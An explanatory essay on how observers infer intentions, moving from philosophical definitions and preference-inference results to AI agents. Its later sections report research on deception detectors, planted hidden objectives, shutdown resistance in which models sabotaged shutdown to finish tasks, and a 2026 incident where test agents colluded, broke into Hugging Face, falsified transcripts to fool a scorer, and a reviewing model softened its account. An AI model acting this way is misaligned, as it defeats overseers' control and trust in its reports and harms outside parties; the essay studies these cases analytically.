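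The definition uses sets of results because people can have several aims at once. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 units to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing each death separately would therefore imply that he intends neither. He would have no reason to plant the bomb only if both were going to die anyway, so he intends both deaths.

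### What the definition depends on

The choice of reference set can change which results count as aims. Suppose Ana uses the lamp because she is saving the torch's batteries for the walk home. If we compare using the lamp with staying in the dark, her aim is light. If we compare it with using the torch, she would have had light either way, so her aim is to save the batteries. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example of a man who takes a job that impresses his girlfriend, when everyone expected him to take an equally well-paid one that would have pleased his parents. If we compare the job he took with the one he was expected to take, he intends only to impress her. If we compare it with not working, he also intends to earn money. This seems reasonable, since an observer may want to know either why Ana used a light at all or why she chose the lamp, but he has to decide which he is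 asking.

The results also depend on how finely we describe the case. A student values good grades and a job at 10 each and studying at -1, and she believes that good grades will get her the job. Intuitively, she studies for both. But if she were going to get good grades anyway, the job would follow and she would have no reason to study. The smallest set therefore contains only the grades, and the definition doesn't count the job as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades would give her. Accomplishment and the job then also form a smallest set, so the job counts as intended.

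The choice of variables in a model can change which outcomes count as intended. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it round a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If it has a single variable for both, that person intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who can't even imagine the man surviving.

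### Where the definitions disagree

A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but he doesn't intend the patient to die, even if the patient does die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending a particular outcome. An actor intends to bring about an outcome by doing *a* if she intends to affect the relevant variable (here, whether the patient lives), thinks *a* could lead to that outcome, and expects none of the other possible outcomes of *a* to be better for her.

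Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that this picks out the wrong outcome when the best outcome depends on luck. They informally define an actor as intending an outcome of her act if another act would be just as good for her once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. By this definition, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but would still burn it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

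The full definition is about policies, which are rules for acting on what one observes, and about settings, each of which fixes everything that is left to chance. An actor with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting *e* if there are a set of variables Y that includes O, a set of settings for each variable in Y (with *e* among the settings for every variable in O), and an alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, such that:

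- EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂ with each variable in Y fixed, in its own settings, as it would be under π).
- No smaller choice of variables or settings meets that condition.

The disagreement shows up in a version without the baby, where a neighbour's floodlight comes on by itself one night in ten. Lamplight is worth 5 to Ana, floodlight is worth 10, and the effort of flipping the switch subtracts 1. Her expected value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 4.5 if she flips it and 0.1 × 10 = 1 if she doesn't. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, she intends to affect the light in the room, and the best light she could end up with is floodlight. So by that definition, when she flips the switch she intends to bring about floodlight, which she can't influence, and doesn't intend to bring about lamplight.

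Ward and colleagues' definition gives a more sensible answer. If Ana were guaranteed lamplight on the nights without floodlight, leaving the switch alone would be worth 5.5, so she intends the lamplight on those nights. Guaranteeing the floodlight on the other nights would change nothing, since it comes on whatever she does. Ward and colleagues' example is a program that recommends videos and does best when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that when results are uncertain, we often say that someone "hopes" for the best outcome rather than intends it. That describes Ana's attitude to the floodlight well, but it still leaves the lamplight out of her intentions.

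Ward and colleagues also prove that an actor can intend an outcome only if her decision influences it and it influences something she values. This rules out the slight warming of the air around the lamp but not the baby's waking, which Ana cares about. The observer therefore still has to ask what she would do if the baby were going to wake anyway.

He may be able to find out by watching. In the behavioural version of the definition, the observer fixes an outcome and sees whether the actor changes her policy. This version agrees with the one based on her utilities if she would choose a best policy however the world changed, and if she prefers a policy to the alternative only when it is strictly better. Real people don't meet these conditions. If the baby starts crying while Ana is reaching for the switch, she may forget her keys and go to the cot. An observer who applied the behavioural definition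 mechanically would conclude that she had been trying to wake the baby.

### The same behaviour, different goals

An agent's mistakes can make the wrong goal fit its behaviour best. The essay *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "It wants sugar" is a reasonable explanation, but "it wants to be in the trap" better predicts where the wasp ends up. Likewise, a weak chess player who loses most of her games behaves, on the whole, like someone who wants to lose.

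The essay's remedy is to include the actor's limits in the explanation: how far ahead she can think, what she knows, and what she wrongly believes. Suppose a sweet berry is worth 2 to an animal and a poisonous one −100, and the animal can't tell them apart. If one berry in twenty is poisonous, a random berry is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1 on average, so the animal sensibly leaves them all. An observer who can tell the berries apart might wrongly conclude that it dislikes sweet ones.

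When the observer can adjust both the agent's goal and its limits, many pairs of goal and limits will fit the same action. If Ana walks past the light switch in the dark, she may want the dark, or she may want light and think the bulb is dead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how severe this problem becomes when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

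The observer's task is easier if he already knows the actor's whole policy π, because he can then predict everything she will do. He wants to split this policy into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. A pair (*p*, R) fits if *p*(R) = π.

Any reward function at all belongs to some pair that fits. Whatever R the observer picks, he can combine it with a planner that ignores R and always produces π. So even complete knowledge of Ana's behaviour doesn't rule out any goal. Suppose that she uses the lamp when she is alone and the torch when the baby is asleep in the room. These all fit:

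| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Light, and sleep for the baby | Sensibly |
| Darkness, and a baby that is awake | She always does what serves her wants worst |
| Nothing | She does the same things whatever she wants |
| To use the lamp when alone and the torch near the baby | She does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |
| Not to use the lamp when alone or the torch near the baby | She does whatever is least rewarding at that moment |

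Most people would reject all but the top row, and they might say that the others are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is a mistake. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument then has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits also yields the policy, since one only has to run the planner on the reward function. That takes a few extra instructions, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
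2. A few instructions are also enough to turn the policy into any of the pairs in the bottom three rows. For example, "reward her for whatever the policy does" defines the reward function in the fourth row. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A realistic pair has to contain more information than the policy does, because it has to specify which of the actor's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. So it is probably more complex than the bottom three.
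4. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives the same behaviour, just as two minus signs cancel out. Ana's perverse twin in the second row is therefore almost exactly as simple as the sensible Ana.

If this is right, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs in the bottom three rows and can't distinguish Ana's goals from their opposites. More observation wouldn't help either, because the observer already knows the whole policy.

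The third step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and between people, and that one person may change her judgement after hearing an argument. People's judgements of their own values can also change with the order in which questions are asked. The result also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic pair has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express the steps in their argument briefly, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

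People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few modest ones, together with enough data, will be sufficient to work out what people want.

We can easily think of assumptions that would help with Ana. If we assume that people don't systematically defeat their own aims, we can reject the second and fifth rows. If we assume that Ana would behave differently if she wanted different things, we can reject the third. If we assume that people mostly want results rather than a particular movement on each occasion, we can reject the fourth. Inverse planning relies on a similar assumption, that actors usually choose the best action.

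These assumptions leave plenty of room for error. If Ana misses her bus every Tuesday, she may underestimate how long it takes to find her keys, or she may not much want to make the trip. Either could be true of a fairly normal person.

### Four tests

Given such assumptions, an observer can learn a lot by changing Ana's situation. Suppose Tom is asleep on the sofa, the torch is within reach, and Ana is about to flip the lamp switch. One explanation is that she wants light to find her keys, is saving the torch's batteries for the walk home, and is sorry that she will wake Tom. The other is that she wants to wake Tom and is using the light only to do that.

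| What the observer does | If she is looking for her keys | If she wants to wake Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a belief: convinces her that Tom will sleep through the light | She flips the switch, with a better conscience | She leaves the switch and shakes him by the shoulder |
| Offers another means: holds up his phone to light the floor | She accepts | She flips the switch anyway |
| Supplies the supposed end: hands her the keys | She leaves the switch alone | She flips it anyway |
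| Removes the suspected extraneous goal: offers her a lift home, so that she needn't save the batteries | She uses the torch | She flips the switch anyway |

Under each explanation, at least one test should make Ana change what she does. This matters because carrying on as before is weak evidence by itself. She might still flip the switch after being offered a lift because she wasn't listening.

With the invented numbers used earlier, the observer was 75% confident that Ana was looking for her keys. Suppose he thinks the predictions in the table are 90% reliable and hands her the keys. If she leaves the switch alone, his confidence rises to about 96%. If she flips it anyway, it falls to 25%.

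If Ana accepts the light from the phone, she wants light, but the observer still doesn't know why she ignored the torch. If she still ignores the torch after he offers her a lift, she probably wasn't saving the batteries. She may think the torch is broken, or she may have another goal he hasn't considered.

The tests work only if Ana notices the change. If Tom wakes up but lies still with his eyes closed, she will flip the switch whichever explanation is right. The tests also work better if she doesn't realise she is being tested. If she wanted to wake Tom and was embarrassed about it, she might accept the phone and pretend to search the carpet.

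Ana may also want both to find her keys and to wake Tom, like Louis with his bomb. If either goal is reason enough to use the lamp, she will flip the switch even after the observer hands her the keys, and she would also have flipped it if Tom had woken by himself. The observer then has to satisfy both goals at once. If she has her keys and Tom is already talking to her, but she still flips the switch, neither goal explains it. The observer might then remember that she bought a new bulb this morning and may want to test it.

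## Judging what an artificial agent is trying to do

The observer could test Ana because he already knew a lot about people. He knows much less about what an artificial agent might want.

The agents discussed here run on language models, programs that have learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Developers turn a model into an agent by letting some of its output run commands, such as searching a website or editing a file, and giving it the results. Suppose Ana asks such an agent to book the cheapest hotel near Leeds station, and it books the second cheapest. She can try to explain this with the same kinds of premises the observer used about her, but she has to look for them in different places.

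| Premise | Where Ana can look | How it can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's end | Her own instruction, or what the agent writes about its purpose | It may have read the instruction differently, and its account of its purpose is only more output |
| Its causal beliefs | What it writes about the hotels | It may write that a hotel is full without having checked |
| An extraneous goal from other instructions | The text that the booking company puts before hers | She probably can't see this text |
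| An extraneous goal from training | Its behaviour in many other cases | Training may have favoured hotels that earlier customers rated highly, which she could mistake for a taste for expensive ones |

If the company told the agent to prefer rooms that guests can cancel, that preference has the same effect as the sleeping baby. Ana may be right that the agent was trying to find her a cheap room, and right about its beliefs about prices, but still wrong about which room it would book. The company could reveal the preference by showing her the agent's instructions. A preference that comes from training is harder to find because it may not be written down anywhere.

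### Two unknowns

People often attribute beliefs to language models without much trouble. A programmer notices that Gemini, Google's model, thinks he is using one tool when he is using another, so he corrects his instructions and tries again. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda give this example in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), but they argue that such attributions can be much harder to make about models than about animals. They ask how to test a program meant to detect when a model is deceiving people. The test requires clear examples of deception, and whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve.

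The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict what the system does. Desires, beliefs and actions are related, so knowing two of them often lets us work out the third. We know roughly what animals want, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. If a dog leaves a sausage alone until its owner goes out, we can assume that it wants the sausage and conclude that it expected the owner to stop it.

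We may have only a language model's actions as evidence of its goals. Researchers disagree about what drives models have, if they have any. Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors, so its goal might be to reduce errors. But Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, which we don't expect animals to think about.

A model's beliefs are uncertain as well, because they can change with the prompt, the text the model receives. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini an instruction saying it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini claimed to be Qwen, and they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They think the instruction really changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

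Gemini behaved differently with prompts from MASK, a set of honesty tests. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who has to answer the president's questions about a security breach. Gemini assured the president that the documents were safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. When told after MASK prompts that it could stop role-playing, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again. An observer who concludes that Gemini was trying to deceive someone may have overlooked the goal of writing a convincing scene.

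Two goals can also produce behavior that seems to serve a third. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help him build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Google's model Gemma often gave a wrong letter, as if it were trying to trick him, but then explained that its answer was meant to disrupt his plan, which would be strange if it were trying to deceive him. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma "wanted" both to refuse and to obey the demand for a single letter, and that the wrong answer was a compromise. They say it may instead have been trying to deceive him and failed to suppress its usual disclaimer.

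When an agent's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, an observer can explain the same action with different combinations of the two, much as he could with a person's goals and rationality. If the booking agent passes over the cheapest hotel, it may want the lowest price but think that hotel is full. Or it may know that the hotel has rooms but want a booking that Ana can cancel.

This problem seems worst for models that only converse. As Smith and colleagues point out, we catch people lying when they act against what they say, but a model in a conversation can do nearly nothing except say things. An agent that books hotels gives Ana more evidence because it also acts. She also has a reasonable first guess about its goal, which is that it is trying to do what she asked. This guess can help explain the agent's actions as hunger helps explain the dog's, though it is less reliable because an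 agent may have conflicting instructions.

### Reflexes and stored answers

Looking for a goal at all may also be a mistake. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it whines just as before, it is probably not paying attention to what the owner believes.

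They apply the same distinction to a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. An observer who sees the model only with Alice might think it wants to mislead her. More likely, her name triggers a response, and the model isn't trying to make her believe anything. If it wanted Alice to hold a false belief, it would have some reason to try again when she looked up the right answer, but the observer has no reason to expect another attempt if the model has only learned a response.

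Smith and colleagues also imagine a program that only looks up stored answers in an enormous table. From outside, some of its answers could look like deliberate deception, but nothing inside the program would distinguish them from the rest. Most people would hesitate to say that the table wants anything. Dennett's standard is more permissive. It requires only that talk of wants and beliefs predict behaviour, and a large enough table might meet it.

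One could stop attributing beliefs and aims to a model and record only what it does in each situation. Smith and colleagues think this might be a promising practical approach, but it would no longer be a way of detecting deception, since calling something deceptive implies that it has beliefs and aims. Ana could still note that the agent books the second-cheapest hotel when the cheapest is non-refundable, but she would have less basis for predicting what it will do about flights.

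### What a model writes about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer or act. Reading it can seem like an ideal way to learn an agent's goals. Today's models are much less capable when they can't write out their thoughts, so a complicated plan is likely to leave some trace in the text. If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, Smith and colleagues think this is usually evidence that it does intend to.

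They don't think the reverse holds. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, and a model may have a goal that never appears in what it writes. Future models may be able to do more without writing anything down, write in a code that people can't read, or reason without words. If the builder of a deception detector counts a model as deceptive only when it writes that it is deceiving, he also can't test whether the detector catches unwritten deception.

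How much an observer can conclude from silence depends on how likely the agent was to mention the goal. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the booking agent favours hotels that pay the company a commission, and its reasoning says nothing about commissions. If an agent with that goal would mention it 80% of the time, the chance that this agent has it drops to about 2%. If such an agent would mention it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 8%. (These numbers are invented, and in practice he may have no good way to estimate the 80% or the 20%.)

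An agent can leave out a goal without hiding it. Ana didn't mention the baby when someone asked why she wanted light, and Broome's shopper was wrong for weeks about which day she intended to shop. So the observer can treat an artificial agent's written reasoning like a person's answer to "Why?", as suggesting a goal that he can then test by changing the situation.

### Goals that researchers plant

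Researchers can make such inferences easier to check by giving a model a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) had investigators look for an objective that the experimenters had planted, so the investigators' conclusions could be checked against a known answer, which an observer of Ana rarely has.

One way to plant a belief is to train the model on invented documents that describe a world in which the belief is true. Smith and colleagues expected this to solve their problem but came to doubt it. Training on examples directly shapes what a model does, and it may produce only a reflex, as with Alice. Even when the documents work, the experimenters have to find out whether the model believes what they intended, using the same methods as they would with any other model. A case study that Smith and colleagues cite found that such training only sometimes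 succeeds, and that it is less successful when the belief is implausible.

Checking becomes even harder if experimenters also train the model not to reveal what it believes, because they can no longer just ask it. Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying beliefs that affect more than what a model asserts. For example, experimenters have trained models to believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and not to say so. The belief still influences what else the model writes, so an investigator can look for its effects there.

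### Models that resist being shut down

For *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown and carried on.

The user had asked the models to finish the maths problems, which they couldn't do after a shutdown. An observer who draws the obvious conclusion, that the models wanted to preserve themselves, may therefore have overlooked the task they were given.

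In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tried to separate the two explanations. They built a similar environment, in which the model had to submit all its answers at the end, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version.

| What Gemini was dealing with | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown message in the middle of the task, without advance warning | 7% |
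| The same message, after an instruction that it must comply if one came | 84% |
| The same message, after an instruction that complying took precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, with a warning that the shutdown would wipe the model and make way for a newer one | 100% |
| A request to shut down after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% makes Gemini look more defiant than it was. The investigators counted Gemini as failing to comply unless it immediately asked for the next problem, and often it just tried to submit its answers early or save its work. But in the version with an 84% compliance rate, it sometimes tried to disable the shutdown despite instructions to allow it.

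The last three rows separate the explanations. If Gemini had been trying to survive, it would have had the same reason to resist when the instructions prioritised the shutdown and when the maths was already finished. The threat to wipe it should have made that reason stronger. If it was trying to finish the maths, it should have stopped resisting in all three cases, and it did. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these three versions, across 500 episodes each. Gemini never resisted in 1,000 episodes of each version, so its true rate of resistance in any one of them is probably below about 0.3%, though it could be higher with slightly different wording.

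Gemini's remarks also fit this explanation. Whenever it didn't follow an instruction to comply, it wrote that it needed to find a way to complete its task or at least avoid losing its progress. Google DeepMind's team used these remarks to decide what to change in the instructions, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the remarks being accurate.

The threat to wipe the model is a weaker test than it looks, because Gemini often questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Among the episodes in which Gemini failed to comply, a second copy of the model found such doubts in a third of those without a warning and 89% of those with one. People spot-checked the second copy's judgements. If Gemini didn't believe it would really be wiped, its calm shows little about how it would respond to a real threat.

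Palisade tried increasingly firm instructions, the last of which said that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer wording reduced resistance but didn't end it in OpenAI's models. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports that in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete a simple task. They were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow the shutdown when it came from the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up the model, than when it came from the user.

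Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found that they worked less well than the team's own prompt. That prompt also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini sometimes stopped giving commands, thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown. They conclude that the models are too sensitive to wording for this environment to reveal any mild preference for survival.

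"Ambiguity" seems a poor description of an instruction that takes priority over all others. A model that resists after reading it may still be trying to finish the maths, but then it is giving the maths more weight than the user told it to. So there is better evidence that the models were pursuing their task than that they had misunderstood what they should do.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post raised a different objection. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down before achieving it, and researchers call a subgoal that serves many different goals "instrumentally convergent". On this view, resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly the behaviour to worry about, and the effect of clearer instructions shows only that, for now, the model gives following instructions a higher priority. One of the investigators replied by distinguishing between avoiding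 a shutdown because it would interfere with the current task and a general tendency towards self-preservation that a model might acquire in training. He thought the first was enough to explain the results, though they didn't rule out the second.

Both sides can accept that the model avoided shutdown as a subgoal of finishing the maths, and neither needs to claim that it values survival for its own sake. They disagree about how easily such a subgoal would spread to other situations. A comment on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggests that there is no sharp line between resisting shutdown for the sake of one task and resisting it in general, and that the first is a short-sighted precursor of the second. The experiments can't settle this, because they compare different instructions to the same models rather than different kinds of training.

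BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, leaves open whether resistance would return if the instructions stayed clear but the pressure to finish the task increased. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026) classifies a wider range of behaviour as aimed at preservation, including cases where models protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. A model's goal of finishing its own task would explain those cases less easily, so they need separate tests.

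### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The natural explanation is that they wanted to cheat on the test by stealing the answers.

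METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the agents seemed to be mainly seeking information about the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research went to OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts.

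The best evidence that the agents wanted more than the flags (the answers to the tasks) is that they kept working after they had them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of work he took part in, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked for every task, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

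They went on because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They had concluded this from reading the paper that describes ExploitGym. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* emphasises how futile this made the whole effort. As with the burnt-out bulb, an observer who knew how the scoring worked, but forgot that the agents didn't, would find the attack senseless.

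The agents may still have wanted something else that counts as an answer, such as a record of how another agent had solved the same task properly. But many were confident that their tasks had no proper solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw.

METR also had a language model read the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and tag every motive it found.

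| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

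These counts don't separate the two leading explanations, since at least 86 agents must have had both motives. METR also had its model assign each agent one primary motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR considers this distinction often ambiguous and didn't have time to check the tags carefully. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting.

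One agent that directed many of the others hoped that Hugging Face's servers were also running the software in the tests. It seems to have lost interest when the agents it sent to look found no connection, as one would expect if access to Hugging Face was only a means to another goal. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

Some of what the agents did makes no sense if each was trying only to pass its own test. Several ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might teach the others something about the scorer. They may have had little to lose, because an agent that had already seen its flag thought the scorer would probably fail it anyway. But some also wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could be where this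 extra goal came from. METR did not investigate this.

An investigator published a personal account on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, and a comment on a crosspost of it suggests a simpler reading. On this reading, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This would explain most of the attack as a chain of subgoals, in which the system tried to learn how the scorer works in order to satisfy it, and tried to satisfy it in order to pass the test. It explains less well why an agent would give up its own chance of passing.

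The agents also had some goals that could have stopped them. Many recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the others for consent to email a researcher for access to data, but dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be social engineering. Usually, though, such concerns made little difference. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An observer who inferred from its note about scope that the agent would stop would have overestimated how much weight it gave to that knowledge.

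When the agents tried to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, their stated reason, in the cases METR saw, was always to fool the automated scorer. Anyone who learned of the tampering but not the reason would suspect, mistakenly, that the agents were hiding from people. The agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, which a person checking the transcripts could also have read. METR isn't sure why they left it alone. It found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to escape people's notice, mostly that of Hugging Face or others they were attacking.

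No one could confirm any of this by changing the agents' situation. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI model that METR couldn't use. With access to it, investigators could have truthfully told new agents how the scorer worked and seen whether they simply submitted their flags. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough inquiry should establish, including whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether its behaviour can be traced to particular training. The investigation at OpenAI covered neither question.

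### When the observer is also a model

METR's investigators had six days and more text than they could read, so they left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent uploaded something harmful under an innocent description, the reviewing agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent thought even this summary might be too harsh, partly because other agents in the attack had approved of the upload. METR says it can't rule out that the model deliberately misled the investigators.

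In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models infer intentions in a six-player game. Five players are each shown the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, is shown a similar one, such as "apple". Nobody knows at first who the spy is, so even the spy has to work out its own role. The players take turns describing their word in a sentence, without lying, and then vote someone out. The others win if they vote out the spy, and the spy wins if it survives until two players are left or if there is a long run of tied votes.

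Quan and colleagues treat a player's role as its hidden intention and its descriptions as the actions that reveal it. They compared three types of model-based player. The basic type chose its next description or vote directly from the descriptions. A more elaborate type inferred each player's role before deciding what to do. The third also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical steps, to test whether the descriptions fitted its word and its guess about the other word. They ran thirty games for each model and each pairing of player types, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral-8x22B and Mistral-Medium.

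| Type of player | Average win rate as the spy |
|---|---|
| No separate step for inferring roles | 9.58% |
| Infers roles first | 13.75% |
| Infers roles first and uses a theorem prover | 17.08% |

These rates are low partly because the spy is at a disadvantage. Even if each vote removed a player at random, the spy would survive to the last two only a third of the time. The other players found the spy more often than random voting would have. Inferring intentions explicitly before acting on them also seems to help a model, though the models tested are several generations old and newer ones may not need the extra step.

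A spy's win rate measures several abilities, since a spy has to blend in as well as realise that it is the spy. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the game reduces intention to which of two similar words best fits what a player says, and that it leaves out social norms and behaviour over longer periods. The game also gives every player a complete list of possible intentions. A model could therefore play it perfectly and still fail to think of a reason, beyond those already on its list, why an agent broke into another company's servers.
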